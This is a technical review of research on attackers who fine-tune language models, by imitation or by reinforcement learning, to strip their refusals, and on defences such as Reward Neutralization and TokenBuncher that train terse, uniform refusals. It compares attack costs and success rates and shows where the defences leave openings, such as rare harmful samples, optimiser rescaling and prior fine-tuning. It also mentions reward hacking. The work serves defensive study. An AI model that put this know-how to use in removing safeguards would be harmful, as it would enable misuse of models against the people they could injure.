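# Defending language models against harmful fine-tuning with refusals that give attackers little to learn from

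## How attackers use reinforcement learning to remove refusals

Harmful fine-tuning means further training a language model to comply with harmful requests. Companies that release chat models first train them to decline such requests, such as those for help with malware or a weapon. The short text in which a model declines is called a refusal. The tendency to refuse lies in the same parameters (the numbers, or weights, that training adjusts) as everything else the model does, so anyone who can keep training those parameters can also remove it. Fine-tuning is common and mostly harmless, and firms use it to adapt a general model to their own documents, programming language or tone.

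Most research on harmful fine-tuning has assumed that the attacker trains the model to imitate examples of harmful answers. An attacker can also use reinforcement learning (RL), which needs no such examples. The model tries out answers, a scorer rates them, and training makes the higher-rated answers more likely. Since 2025 researchers have built defences aimed at this kind of attack. Two of them, Reward Neutralization and TokenBuncher, train a model to give refusals so short or so similar that the attacker's ratings of them barely differ. The case for these defences is that a model's owner can do little once an attacker has the model, and that RL achieves much more than imitation.

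### What the owner of a model still controls

Some companies keep their models on their own servers and sell fine-tuning as a service. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes how a customer uploads a dataset, the provider runs the training, and the customer gets a customised model without needing expertise or hardware. Attacks come through the uploaded data, which may hide some harmful examples among many innocent ones.

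A host of this kind can step in at every stage. It can inspect the data before training. It can constrain the training itself, as in the method of Nguyen and colleagues, which gives harmful-looking examples less weight in each batch. It can also examine the finished model before handing it over. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that investigates a fine-tuning job using the training data and the finished model, then returns a risk level from 0 to 10.

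A host that inspects training data only for dangerous code can miss the most harmful datasets. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a programming model on three harmful datasets, two about code and one general, and then asked it for malicious code. The general dataset did the most damage on all three of their tests, and the model trained on it complied with 98.48% of one set of cybersecurity requests. They propose that the host add its own fixed safety examples to every training update, whatever data the customer sends.

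Both of these defences address training by imitation, but hosts have begun to sell RL as well. *TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists services from OpenAI, Amazon and Thinking Machines. A filter finds no harmful answers in the data uploaded for an RL job, because the model writes them during training. The filter can still look for harmful prompts, and the host can monitor the answers because the training runs on its own machines.

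None of this applies to an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer publishes so that anyone can train it further on their own computers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that users can switch off a content filter shipped with the weights, and that nobody can monitor use centrally or recall the model. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI reverted to an earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. Thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards are already in circulation.

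So a publisher of weights can add protection only before release, and must build it into the weights themselves. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that a practical defence can at best make this onerous. A defence should therefore be measured by how much harder it makes the attack, or how much less useful it makes the resulting model.

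### Training by imitation and training by reward

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt q is the product of these steps:

p(y | q) = p(y₁ | q) × p(y₂ | q, y₁) × … × p(y_T | q, y₁ … y_T₋₁)

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on pairs of a prompt q and an example answer y. For each pair, the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce −log p(y | q), which is large when the model assigns the example answer a low probability. With enough training, the model writes answers like the examples. An attacker who uses SFT must first write or obtain harmful answers, and the quality of those answers limits the quality of the result.

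In RL, the attacker starts with only prompts. The model samples several answers to each prompt, and a scorer, often another language model trained to recognise harmful text, gives each answer a numerical reward that is high for harmful content and low for refusals. The program then computes each answer's advantage, which is how far its reward is above or below that of comparable answers. It adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, then repeats the process with the updated model.

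RL algorithms differ in what they take as comparable. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second model to estimate what reward to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without one and compares several answers to the same prompt with each other. Feng and colleagues write the attacker's aim as maximising the average of

R(q, y) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

where R is the reward, π_θ is the model under training, π_ref is a fixed reference copy, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the probabilities of the two have drifted apart. The constant β sets how strongly the drift counts against the reward.

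The attacker needs harmful prompts and a scorer, but nothing else that is hard to get. RL reinforces text that the model itself has produced, in its own style and with its own reasoning, whereas SFT pushes it towards text from elsewhere, so one would expect RL to disturb the model's other abilities less. One would also expect RL to stall when the sampled answers all earn the same reward, which the defences try to exploit.

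### How much worse is the RL attack?

Feng and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of the two attacks. Their attacker wants a model that complies with harmful requests and is still competent enough to be useful. The attacker knows machine learning, can build or adapt a scorer, understands in general how safety mechanisms work, and has enough computing power to fine-tune a finished model but not to redo all of its later training. The defender owns the model and can change its weights freely before release, but must keep it good at ordinary tasks and open to benign fine-tuning.

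The comparison covers three models, with roughly 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. The team attacked each model once with RL, using GRPO, and three times with SFT, using a different learning rate (the size of each update step) each time. They matched the attacks on hardware and, roughly, on running time, but less well on data. The main text describes the dataset as the same for both methods, but the appendix lists nearly four times as many examples for the SFT runs as the main text lists for the RL runs. This difference probably favours SFT, if it affects the outcome at all.

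Each attacked model answered requests from two public test sets, HarmBench (400 requests) and StrongREJECT (313). A classifier marked every answer safe or unsafe, and the harmful score is the percentage marked unsafe. The tests of general ability were school-level mathematics problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics problems (MATH) and a broad knowledge test (MMLU-Pro).

Feng and colleagues also built a test, WMDP-evil, to measure whether an attacked model gives correct help. To score well, a model must both agree to answer and know the answer. The test is based on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Many WMDP questions look like ordinary exam questions, which a model has no reason to refuse, so the team had a language model rewrite each question to give the person asking an openly malicious purpose while keeping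 the correct answer the same. They made the malice more explicit in a further pass, then discarded every question that OpenAI's moderation service did not flag.

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the results were as follows. All figures are percentages, and the harmful score is the one on HarmBench.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Harmful score | GSM8K | WMDP-evil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 7.75 | 89.40 | 14.96 |
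| SFT, lowest learning rate | 22.75 | 87.60 | 30.35 |
| SFT, middle learning rate | 38.25 | 33.20 | 52.08 |
| SFT, highest learning rate | 44.00 | 49.40 | 11.80 |
| RL | 45.00 | 89.20 | 65.34 |

RL's harmful score is only slightly higher than that of the most aggressive SFT run (45% versus 44%), though the gap is wider on StrongREJECT (78.59% versus 68.05%). RL's main advantage is that it removed the refusals without reducing the model's math ability. The gentle SFT run also preserved math ability but removed only some of the refusals, while the more aggressive runs removed more but cut the model's GSM8K score by about half or more.

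The harmful score of 45% understates how often the RL-trained model complied. The team also had a larger language model grade the answers from 0 to 10, with 0 for any refusal and higher marks for more useful help. The RL-trained model averaged 9.00 on HarmBench, so at most a tenth of its answers there were refusals. The most aggressive SFT run averaged 6.98. The classifier behind the harmful score evidently does not count as harmful many answers that the grader scored as useful, so this study's harmful scores are better for comparing models than for estimating how often a model complies.

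WMDP-evil scores also need careful interpretation. The published example has four options, so blind guessing would score about 25%. The unattacked model scores only 14.96%, presumably because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. Much of the rise to 65.34% must then come from the model no longer refusing questions whose answers it already knew. Feng and colleagues describe gains in harmful capability, but "access to existing capability" would be a safer description. The distinction may not matter much to a victim, but it matters to anyone asking whether RL teaches a small model new dangerous facts, and this test gives little reason to think it does.

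The mathematics scores after SFT rise from 33.20% at the middle learning rate to 49.40% at the highest, whereas a gradual loss of ability would make them fall steadily. The models may have learned to give short answers from the training examples and skipped the working that such problems require. The comparison does not separate lost ability from changed style, and an attacker with better-written examples might see a smaller drop in scores.

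The pattern holds on the other two models, with differences. On Qwen2.5-3B, RL reached a harmful score of 45.75% and lowered GSM8K only from 81.00% to 78.80%, while the two harsher SFT runs stayed below 40% harmful and cut GSM8K to 40.00% or less. Ministral-8B was the easiest to corrupt with either method. Even the gentlest SFT run raised its harmful score from 21.50% to 42.75% and slightly improved GSM8K, so the GSM8K results show little of the supposed trade-off between harm and competence. RL raised the harmful score further, to 56.50%, and reached 50.14% on WMDP-evil, compared with 29.76% for the best SFT run.

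The team repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA, which saves computing resources by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. RL again preserved the model's mathematical ability (87.80% on GSM8K, against 49.60% for the better SFT run), but its lead on WMDP-evil shrank to about four points, 55.02% against 50.87%. The evidence that RL preserves mathematical ability is therefore stronger than the evidence that it produces a model far more knowledgeable about harmful subjects.

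### Results from other teams

In *HarmRLVR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), a separate group at Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, ran their own comparison on five models. They measured attack success on HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful requests, and counted an attack as successful when a judge model gave the answer the highest of five harmfulness ratings. The accuracy column below averages two text-classification tasks and GSM8K. All figures are percentages.

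| Model | Attack success, SFT → RL | Accuracy: before / after SFT / after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 79.33 → 94.67 | 78.28 / 66.13 / 80.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.00 → 96.00 | 81.00 / 67.43 / 75.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.67 → 92.33 | 87.93 / 87.73 / 88.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 80.67 → 93.33 | 74.33 / 82.83 / 82.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.00 → 89.67 | 88.47 / 88.53 / 88.93 |

RL produced a more harmful model than SFT on all five models, which independently supports TokenBuncher's finding that RL is the more harmful attack. There is less support for its finding that RL also preserves more of the model's accuracy. RL kept clearly more accuracy than SFT only on Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and it still lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by several points. On the other three models, accuracy was about the same after either attack.

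Both studies tested SFT on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but their results differ. In one, SFT at the two higher learning rates severely reduced the model's mathematical performance; in the other, SFT lowered its average accuracy by a fifth of a point. The teams used different example answers, amounts of training and tests, any of which could explain the gap. It seems that SFT can damage a model badly, but a careful attacker can sometimes avoid this. Avoiding the damage appears to take less care with RL.

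Liu and colleagues also measured how far the attacked models' output probabilities had moved from the original model's. On ordinary tasks, the divergence was 0.13 after SFT and 0.02 after RL. RL removed the model's refusals but changed its outputs on ordinary tasks much less than SFT did, which fits the expected mechanism.

Further support is weaker. *Bait* (2026), a paper on RL attacks against models that act as agents, reports that four concurrent papers agree with its finding that harmful RL is more destructive than harmful SFT and leaves the model's abilities intact. It makes this claim in passing in its survey of related work, and the four may include studies already described here.

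Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI tested what an attacker could do with them using RL. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss-120b with a reward for complying with unsafe prompts, and refusals fell to near 0% while scores on general benchmarks held. They then trained it for biology and for hacking contests. The resulting model still fell short of o3, an OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level in both fields, and this contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. The experiment confirms that RL can remove refusals from a model far larger than those in the academic studies, but not that RL beats SFT, because OpenAI tried SFT only briefly, for cybersecurity, and found it "minimally effective" there.

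### What an attack costs

In the TokenBuncher study, the RL attacks took 1.33 to 1.83 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), and the SFT attacks took 1.00 to 1.83. RL therefore needs little or no extra computing, and the attacker doesn't have to collect answers.

Feng and colleagues compare these figures with those for the main alternative way to get a model without refusals, which is to teach a base model that has had no safety training to follow instructions. They cite three published projects that did this in 500, 1,024 and 2,560 GPU-hours, or roughly 270 to 1,400 times as many as the attack used. The multiples are approximate because the projects ran on different and mostly slower processors.

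These numbers also limit what any defence of an open-weight model can achieve. If a defence made the RL attack a thousand times more expensive, an attacker with access to a suitable base model would instruction-tune that model instead, for a few hundred or a few thousand GPU-hours. That is a real obstacle for a lone attacker on a small budget, but the adversary OpenAI had in mind, with a seven-figure sum in dollars to spend on computing, could pay for even the most expensive of the three projects many times over. The threat model in the TokenBuncher paper excludes that adversary by assumption, so its defence should be judged against an attacker with only an afternoon, a rented machine and a list of prompts.

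## When an attacker's reward carries a usable signal

RL stalls when all the sampled answers to a prompt earn the same reward. Unequal rewards give an attacker a usable signal only when the differences push the model towards the harmful answers the attacker wants.

Reward Neutralization and TokenBuncher are both meant to remove that signal, but their specific goals differ. Cao (2025) introduced Reward Neutralization in *Fight Fire with Fire* to keep the average reward of a model's answers low and roughly constant, whatever reward the attacker chooses. Feng and colleagues designed TokenBuncher to lower the entropy of the answers, a measure of how varied they can be. Neither goal is quite the same as making rewards equal, and the difference affects which attacks a defence can stop.

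### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Arguments for these defences tend to conflate four properties of a model's answers to a harmful prompt: a low average reward, small differences in reward, low entropy, and little harmful information in the text. The table describes four invented models, each with only one of these properties. Rewards range from 0 for a refusal to 10, and the standard deviation measures their spread around the average.

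| Property | The model's answers | Average reward | Standard deviation | Entropy | Harmful information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low average reward | 95% varied refusals (reward 0), 5% detailed help (reward 9) | 0.45 | 1.96 | High | Yes |
| Equal rewards | Always detailed help in varied wording (reward 9) | 9 | 0 | High | Yes |
| Low entropy | One fixed refusal (0) or one fixed harmful text (9), equally often | 4.5 | 4.5 | One bit | Yes |
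| Little harmful information | 75% eager but empty text that the scorer overrates (8), 25% refusals (0), all in varied wording | 6 | 3.46 | High | No |

The model with the low average reward is easy to attack because one answer in twenty is already what the attacker wants, and RL will make such answers more common. The model with equal rewards gives RL no signal to learn from, but only because it already complies every time, as a model would after a successful attack.

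The low-entropy model has one bit of entropy, the same as a coin toss. If each of its two texts is 200 tokens long, that averages 0.005 bits per token, which would look negligible in a per-token measurement. But half its answers are harmful, and the rewards differ by nine points.

An attacker who trains the last model gets a strong signal, but it leads to eager but nonsensical answers. This is called reward hacking, where the model finds text that the scorer rates highly but the person training it didn't want. Feng and colleagues saw it in their own attacks, where some highly rated answers would seem harmless to a human reader, so they evaluated the attacked models with a different classifier from the one that supplied the reward.

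Rewarding some harmless answers more than others can also move a model towards harmful ones. Cao prints the answers of one undefended model at several points during an attack. At the first step the model refused and scored 0. At step 10 it still refused but added some lawful suggestions and scored 2, and by step 20 it was giving instructions and scored 9. The lawful suggestions were of no use to a criminal, but they scored higher than a flat refusal, and a reward that favours longer, more forthcoming refusals may have led the model towards compliance. This is a reason to leave alternatives and explanations, as well as dangerous details, out of a minimal-information refusal.

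Some of the properties constrain each other. If the entropy is zero, the model always gives the same answer, so the rewards are equal as long as the scorer gives the same text the same score each time. A very low average reward also limits the spread. On a 0–10 scale with average m, the variance cannot exceed m × (10 − m). This limit is loose, since an average of 0.1 still allows one answer in a hundred to score 10.

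Cao's formula for the aim of Reward Neutralization requires the average reward to be approximately constant and low for every harmful prompt and every possible attacker's reward. No defence can meet this requirement literally. An attacker could make the average high by awarding 9 points to short refusals, or raise it by adding 5 points to every reward, which would leave every advantage unchanged. Rewards can be equal under every possible scorer only if the model always gives the same answer, so the literal claim becomes a claim about the entropy of the model's answers. A more plausible, weaker claim is that a scorer that measures harmful detail will give nearly the same reward to all terse refusals, even when their wording differs.

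### How GRPO and RLOO turn rewards into updates

GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives each one

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four answers earn rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 2, the mean is 1.25, so the deviations are −0.25 three times and +0.75 once. The standard deviation is 0.433, and dividing by it gives advantages of −0.58 three times and +1.73 once. If the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 9, the mean is 3, the deviations are −2 three times and +6 once, and the standard deviation is 3.46. The advantages are the same as before, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between the rewards.

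Reinforce Leave-One-Out (RLOO), another common RL algorithm, subtracts the average reward of the other answers from each answer's reward. It does not rescale the difference, so the difference keeps its original size.

| Rewards | GRPO advantages | RLOO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 2 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 | −0.33, −0.33, −0.33, +1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 9 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 | −2.67, −2.67, −2.67, +8 |

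For four equal rewards, the GRPO formula gives zero divided by zero. Training programs usually add a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes the result zero.

A defence that shrinks reward differences without eliminating them may slow an RLOO attack while barely affecting the size of GRPO's updates. If one answer in a group of K scores higher than the rest, and the rest are tied, GRPO gives it an advantage of √(K − 1), whatever the gap. This advantage grows with group size, from 1.73 for the groups of four in the TokenBuncher study to 3.87 for the groups of sixteen in Cao's.

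Cao's approximate form of GRPO shows the same thing. It compares answers in pairs and raises the probability of the higher-scoring one, regardless of the margin. In this form, rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1 train the model as strongly as rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 9. Only ties help the defender here, however low the average reward is.

Exact ties are also rare unless the texts are identical, because the scorer in the attacks by Feng and colleagues outputs a continuous number. Four refusals rated 1.000, 1.001, 1.001 and 1.002 have GRPO advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, which are as large as those in an attack that is going well.

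The outcome then depends on what causes the tiny differences in ratings. If they come from incidental phrasing, the updates favour one refusal over another, but should largely cancel out over many prompts. If refusals that explain a little more get slightly higher ratings, the updates add up in a direction the attacker can use. A defender can remove the differences by making the refusals identical, or try to ensure that any remaining differences are unrelated to harmfulness.

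REINFORCE++, another algorithm in the TokenBuncher study, samples only one answer per prompt and compares its reward with those of the answers to other prompts in the same batch. If three refusals earn a reward of 1 each and a fourth answer earns 9, the refusals get a negative advantage, even if the model would have refused those three prompts every time. When all the answers to a prompt earn equal rewards, these updates still happen but cancel on average, because lowering the probability of whichever refusal was sampled raises that of the others, and a later sample can reverse the change. Low entropy adds protection that equal rewards alone do not provide, because when the model has only one refusal to give, with a probability close to 1, the updates have almost nothing to shift.

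### How likely an attacker is to find a rare harmful answer

A defended model might refuse almost every time and still, very occasionally, comply. Suppose that it gives a harmful answer with probability 1 in 10,000. The standard GRPO attack in the TokenBuncher study samples 12,800 answers in total. The chance that at least one of them is harmful is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^12,800 ≈ 0.72

or 72%. If the probability of a harmful answer is 1 in a million, the chance falls to about 1.3%. For an attack five times as long, with 64,000 answers, the two figures are 99.8% and 6.2%.

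Ordinary safety tests cannot distinguish these two models. If a tester puts each of HarmBench's 400 requests to a model once, the chance of seeing no harmful answer is about 96% when the model's rate of harmful answers is 1 in 10,000, and almost 100% when it is 1 in a million. Both models would probably get a harmful score of 0%. The attack is a far more sensitive test because it samples many more answers and trains the model on the results.

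When a harmful answer appears in a group with three equally rated refusals, GRPO gives it an advantage of +1.73, the same as in an undefended model. But reinforcing one answer may not make harmful answers common. For the model to produce about one in every training step of 128 samples, their probability must rise nearly eightyfold, from 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 128. The attacker in the TokenBuncher study has 4,000 prompts and uses 3,200 prompt slots in a standard run, so most prompts come up at most once, and reinforcing a harmful answer to one prompt helps the attacker only if it changes the answers to others. Cao found that repeating a handful of prompts is enough against undefended models, and an attacker who does this gives each rare answer more chances to recur.

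Feng and colleagues saw the effect of stray harmful answers in an early version of their defence, which trained the model directly for low entropy on a set of harmful prompts. During the first ten steps of an attack, most answers scored in the same low range, but a noticeable fraction scored as harmful. The low entropy had not carried over to all of the attacker's prompts. After the attack, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had a harmful score of 40.50% on HarmBench, compared with 45.00% for the undefended model. Average entropy can therefore be low even when the model still gives varied answers to a minority of prompts, which an attack will exploit.

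### Why small reward differences slow learning

The argument so far has been about individual samples, but researchers have also studied mathematically how fast RL can learn on average when the rewards barely differ. They focus on the gradient, which lists the slope of the average reward with respect to each of the model's parameters. RL moves the parameters along an estimate of this gradient, so if the gradient is close to zero, the average reward changes very slowly.

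Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, studied ordinary RL fine-tuning rather than attacks, and wanted to explain why it sometimes fails to improve a reward that is still far from its maximum. Let V(q) be the average reward of a model's answers to a prompt q, with rewards between −1 and 1, and let σ be the standard deviation of those rewards. They proved that

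‖∇V(q)‖ ≤ 6 · T · γ · σ^(2/3)

The left side is the overall size of the gradient. On the right, T is the length of the answers in tokens, and γ measures how strongly the parameters can change the model's logits, the raw scores that the softmax function turns into token probabilities. If σ goes to zero, the gradient also goes to zero.

The average reward does not appear on the right-hand side. A model is stuck when the answers it is likely to give all have nearly the same reward, whether that reward is high or low. Because the standard deviation is raised to the power of two-thirds, making it 1,000 times smaller makes the limit only 100 times smaller. Razin and colleagues derived a similar result for PPO, with an extra term that is zero at the start of each round of training.

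The experiments used GPT-2 and T5-base, which are small and now old. In three of the seven datasets in a public benchmark, the model's answers to many prompts had nearly equal, poor rewards. RL changed the rewards on these prompts less than on others. This difference was much smaller with SFT, which does not compare the model's own answers.

RL might have failed only because the good answers were never sampled. To rule that out, the team built classification tasks with so few possible outputs that they could compute the exact gradient over all of them. They first trained each model to spread its probability over several labels, then rewarded a label outside that set. RL still did not reach a high reward in a reasonable time, while SFT did so quickly. This suggests that a rare harmful answer may be slow to learn from even for an attacker who could find it at will. However, the experiment covered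 only classification tasks, and the exact gradient lacks the occasional large update that a sampled group can produce.

Razin and colleagues also tried to fix the problem. On a question-answering dataset, a higher learning rate, more random sampling and an entropy bonus all failed to improve on standard RL, which reached a training reward of 0.101. A short phase of SFT before RL raised the reward to 0.537. Using examples for only 1% of the prompts and 40% of the usual SFT steps, RL still reached 96% of the reward that followed a full SFT phase. SFT helps by making better-rewarded answers probable enough for RL to reinforce, and an attacker could try the same thing on a defended model.

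The 2023 bound describes the gradient at one moment, so it doesn't rule out rapid growth once training begins. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) largely ruled this out. They proved that when the variance of the reward is low at the start, the gradient cannot grow quickly, and the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the initial variance to the power −1/3. Making the variance 1,000 times smaller therefore raises this minimum time only tenfold. The proof assumes very small steps and exact gradients.

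In the 2025 paper, the team trained a language model of 2.8 billion parameters with RLOO under several scorers. One scorer ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave all the answers similar scores. The model improved more slowly with it than with less accurate scorers that separated the answers more widely. After one pass through the data, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in the reward used for training was 0.98. An attacker with an excellent detector of harmful text may therefore make little progress if the detector gives all of the model's usual refusals similar scores. The model could learn faster from a cruder detector that separates them, though perhaps in a useless direction.

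Reward variance depends on both the model and the scorer, and Razin and colleagues proved that a scorer can work well for one model and badly for another. A defender therefore can't rely on a test against one scorer to predict what will happen with another. Doubling every reward quadruples the variance, so comparisons between scorers make sense only after their rewards have been put on the same scale.

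Neither theorem covers GRPO directly. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so for a large group its average update is roughly ∇V(q)/σ. Dividing the 2023 bound by σ leaves a factor of σ^(−1/3), which grows as σ shrinks, so the bound no longer shows that the update is small. Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also held in experiments with GRPO, so learning may be slow in practice, but a defender facing GRPO cannot rely on the proofs.

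### What low entropy guarantees

When a model's answers to a prompt are nearly the same, their rewards differ little. Razin and colleagues noted in 2023 that earlier work had shown that gradients vanish when a model's outputs are almost deterministic, but they set this case aside because language models rarely behave that way. TokenBuncher deliberately makes a model's outputs almost deterministic, but only for harmful prompts.

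Feng and colleagues give a theorem to support it. Let J be the attacker's objective as before, the average reward minus β times the KL penalty. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The reward never exceeds a fixed size, R_max.
- The trained model stays close to the reference model, in the sense that the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities for any answer never exceeds κ in size.
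- The parameters can change the logits only at a limited rate, L.

Under these assumptions,

‖∇J‖ ≤ C · √H, with C = L · (R_max + βκ)

where H is the entropy of the model's answers, averaged over the harmful prompts. The proof has four steps.

1. Combine the reward and the KL penalty for each answer into one number, A. The first two assumptions keep its size below R_max + βκ. The gradient of J is then the average of A times the gradient of log π(y), where π(y) is the model's probability for the answer y.
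2. With respect to the logits, the gradient of log π(y) is e_y − π. Here π is the list of all answer probabilities, and e_y is a list with a 1 for the sampled answer and a 0 for every other. If the model nearly always gives one answer, the two lists almost coincide for that answer, and their difference is close to zero. The average squared length of the difference is 1 − Σπ(y)². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gradient with respect to the logits is at most (R_max + βκ) · √(1 − Σπ(y)²).
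3. Connect this to entropy. Jensen's inequality gives Σπ(y)² ≥ e^(−H), so 1 − Σπ(y)² ≤ 1 − e^(−H) ≤ H.
4. Multiply by L to get from the logits to the parameters, then average over the prompts.

The theorem correctly shows that, with the other quantities fixed, the average gradient approaches zero as the entropy approaches zero. It is much less informative about a real model, whose entropy is small but above zero.

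One weakness of the theorem is that its limit on the gradient scales with the square root of the entropy, so making the entropy 100 times lower makes the limit only ten times lower. The true gradient may shrink faster, so a weak guarantee isn't evidence that the protection is weak. Take a model with just two answers, a refusal with reward 0 and a harmful answer with reward 1, and ignore the KL penalty. If the probability of the harmful answer drops from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the entropy falls by a factor of 55 and the theorem's limit by a factor of about 7, while the actual gradient with respect to the logits falls by a factor of 99.

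The theorem also concerns the entropy of whole answers, whereas TokenBuncher's training lowers the average entropy per token. Entropy adds up over the tokens of an answer. At 0.01 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), a 10-token refusal has 0.1 nats in total, and the factor √H is 0.32. A 200-token answer has 2 nats, and √H is 1.41. But √H is an upper bound on √(1 − Σπ(y)²), which can never exceed 1, so at that length the entropy bound is uninformative. Short refusals therefore help even a defence that works through entropy, because they have fewer places where the model could have written something else. This gives Reward Neutralization and TokenBuncher more in common than their descriptions suggest.

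Another difficulty is hidden in the constant C. Feng and colleagues write that most neural networks satisfy the third assumption, but the proof applies softmax to whole answers, and the number of possible answers is enormous. The limit L may therefore exist but be far too large to give a meaningful bound. The 2023 bound by Razin and colleagues works token by token instead and makes the effect of length explicit.

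The most important gap is between the average gradient and the update that a training program makes. The theorem uses raw rewards, while GRPO normalises them and computes each update from a sample of answers. The proof can be partly repaired because a GRPO advantage in a group of K answers never exceeds √(K − 1). Leaving the KL penalty aside, the same steps then limit the average size of a GRPO update to a multiple of √H. Low entropy therefore still limits the update after GRPO's division, whereas the bounds based on reward differences no longer hold.

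The average gradient can be small even when a few groups contribute a great deal, because most groups contribute almost nothing. When a rare harmful answer appears among three identical refusals, its advantage is 1.73 and the difference e_y − π is close to its greatest possible length, so the group produces about as large an update as any group can. For an attack of limited length, the probability of finding even one such answer may be more informative to a defender than the average gradient.

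Small gradients may also fail to slow an attacker's learning because the optimiser can rescale them. The attackers in both studies used AdamW, a standard program for applying gradients, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running measure of its recent size. If every gradient in a run is ten times smaller, AdamW takes steps of roughly the same size as before. Razin and colleagues considered this objection for the closely related optimiser Adam and replied that Adam rescales the whole batch together, so prompts with little spread in reward still contribute far less than the others. Their experiments used Adam, and learning was slow. But this reply only works if the batch also contains prompts with larger differences in reward. An attacker's batch may consist entirely of harmful prompts that the model refuses in the same way, leaving no larger gradients to outweigh the small ones.

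Rescaling cannot improve a gradient's direction. If most of the remaining gradient comes from accidental differences between refusals, AdamW amplifies those differences along with any trace of a useful signal. A small gradient is therefore poor protection by itself. A defence is more reliable if harmful answers are too rare for the attacker to sample and the remaining differences between refusals are unrelated to harm.

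### Attackers who can only send prompts

An attacker without access to a model's weights or to a fine-tuning service can still send prompts and use differences between the replies to adjust the next prompt. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) tried to calculate how many queries such an attack needs.

They treat an attack as an attempt to learn a hidden property, such as whether a prompt gets past the model's refusals or what its secret instructions say. Let I be the mutual information between a reply and that property, which is the number of bits by which one reply reduces the attacker's uncertainty. If ε is the error rate the attacker will accept, their theorem states that

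number of queries ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

where I is the most that any single query can reveal. For an error rate of 1%, replies that reveal 0.1 bits each would require at least 67 queries, and replies that reveal 0.01 bits at least 665.

The theorem cannot be right in this general form. Suppose that the hidden property is the answer to a yes-or-no question, that both answers are equally likely, and that the model's reply always gives the correct answer. The reply reveals one bit, so a single query is enough, but for an error rate of 0.1% the formula gives a minimum of ten. The last step of the proof does not follow from the earlier ones. A standard result, Fano's inequality, supports a weaker statement, in which the attacker's initial uncertainty, less a small allowance for error, replaces log₂(1/ε). For a yes-or-no property this uncertainty is at most one bit. For a long hidden text it can be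 large enough that the original formula holds. In both cases the minimum number of queries is still inversely proportional to the information in each reply.

The experiments support that proportion. Kaneko and Baldwin attacked seven language models to extract hidden instructions, obtain harmful answers, and recover text the models had been trained to forget. For attacks that adjusted each prompt based on previous replies, halving the information per reply roughly doubled the number of queries needed. Attacks that only paraphrased a starting prompt needed far more queries and did not follow the pattern. The information values are estimates from trained networks and tend to be too low, so the proportion is more reliable than the exact number of bits.

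Attackers needed far fewer queries when the service showed them more. They needed about a thousand when they saw only the text of the reply, about a hundred when they also saw the logits, and a few dozen when they saw the model's full written reasoning. Less random sampling made replies more uniform, so each reply gave attackers less information and they needed more queries. A terse or uniform refusal should hinder a prompt-only attacker for the same reason, although the experiments changed how the models sampled their answers and did not train them to refuse differently.

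This protection does not carry over to open-weight models. Anyone with the weights can control sampling and read the logits of every token, including unlikely ones that never appear in the reply. Two identically worded refusals can come from very different token probabilities, and a model that always outputs the same refusal may still rank a harmful continuation just below it. TokenBuncher therefore adds noise to the lower-ranked tokens.

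## Training refusals that say as little as possible

Reward Neutralization is the earlier and simpler of the two defences. Cao, an independent researcher, published it as a preprint in May 2025. The method uses RL to train a model to refuse with just "no". The theory is that an attacker's scorer will then rate all the refusals alike, so the attacker's RL will have no differences in reward to learn from.

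### How the training works

Cao begins with an ordinary chat model. Such a model already refuses most harmful requests, often in a sentence or two that gives a reason and offers other help. For each harm domain, such as cybercrime, Cao assembled 60 to 80 varied harmful prompts. Training then repeats three steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to a prompt.
2. A scorer rates each answer from 0 to 10. Refusals that convey nothing beyond the refusal itself get the highest ratings. Explanations, technical details and elaboration of any kind lower the rating, even when the answer does refuse.
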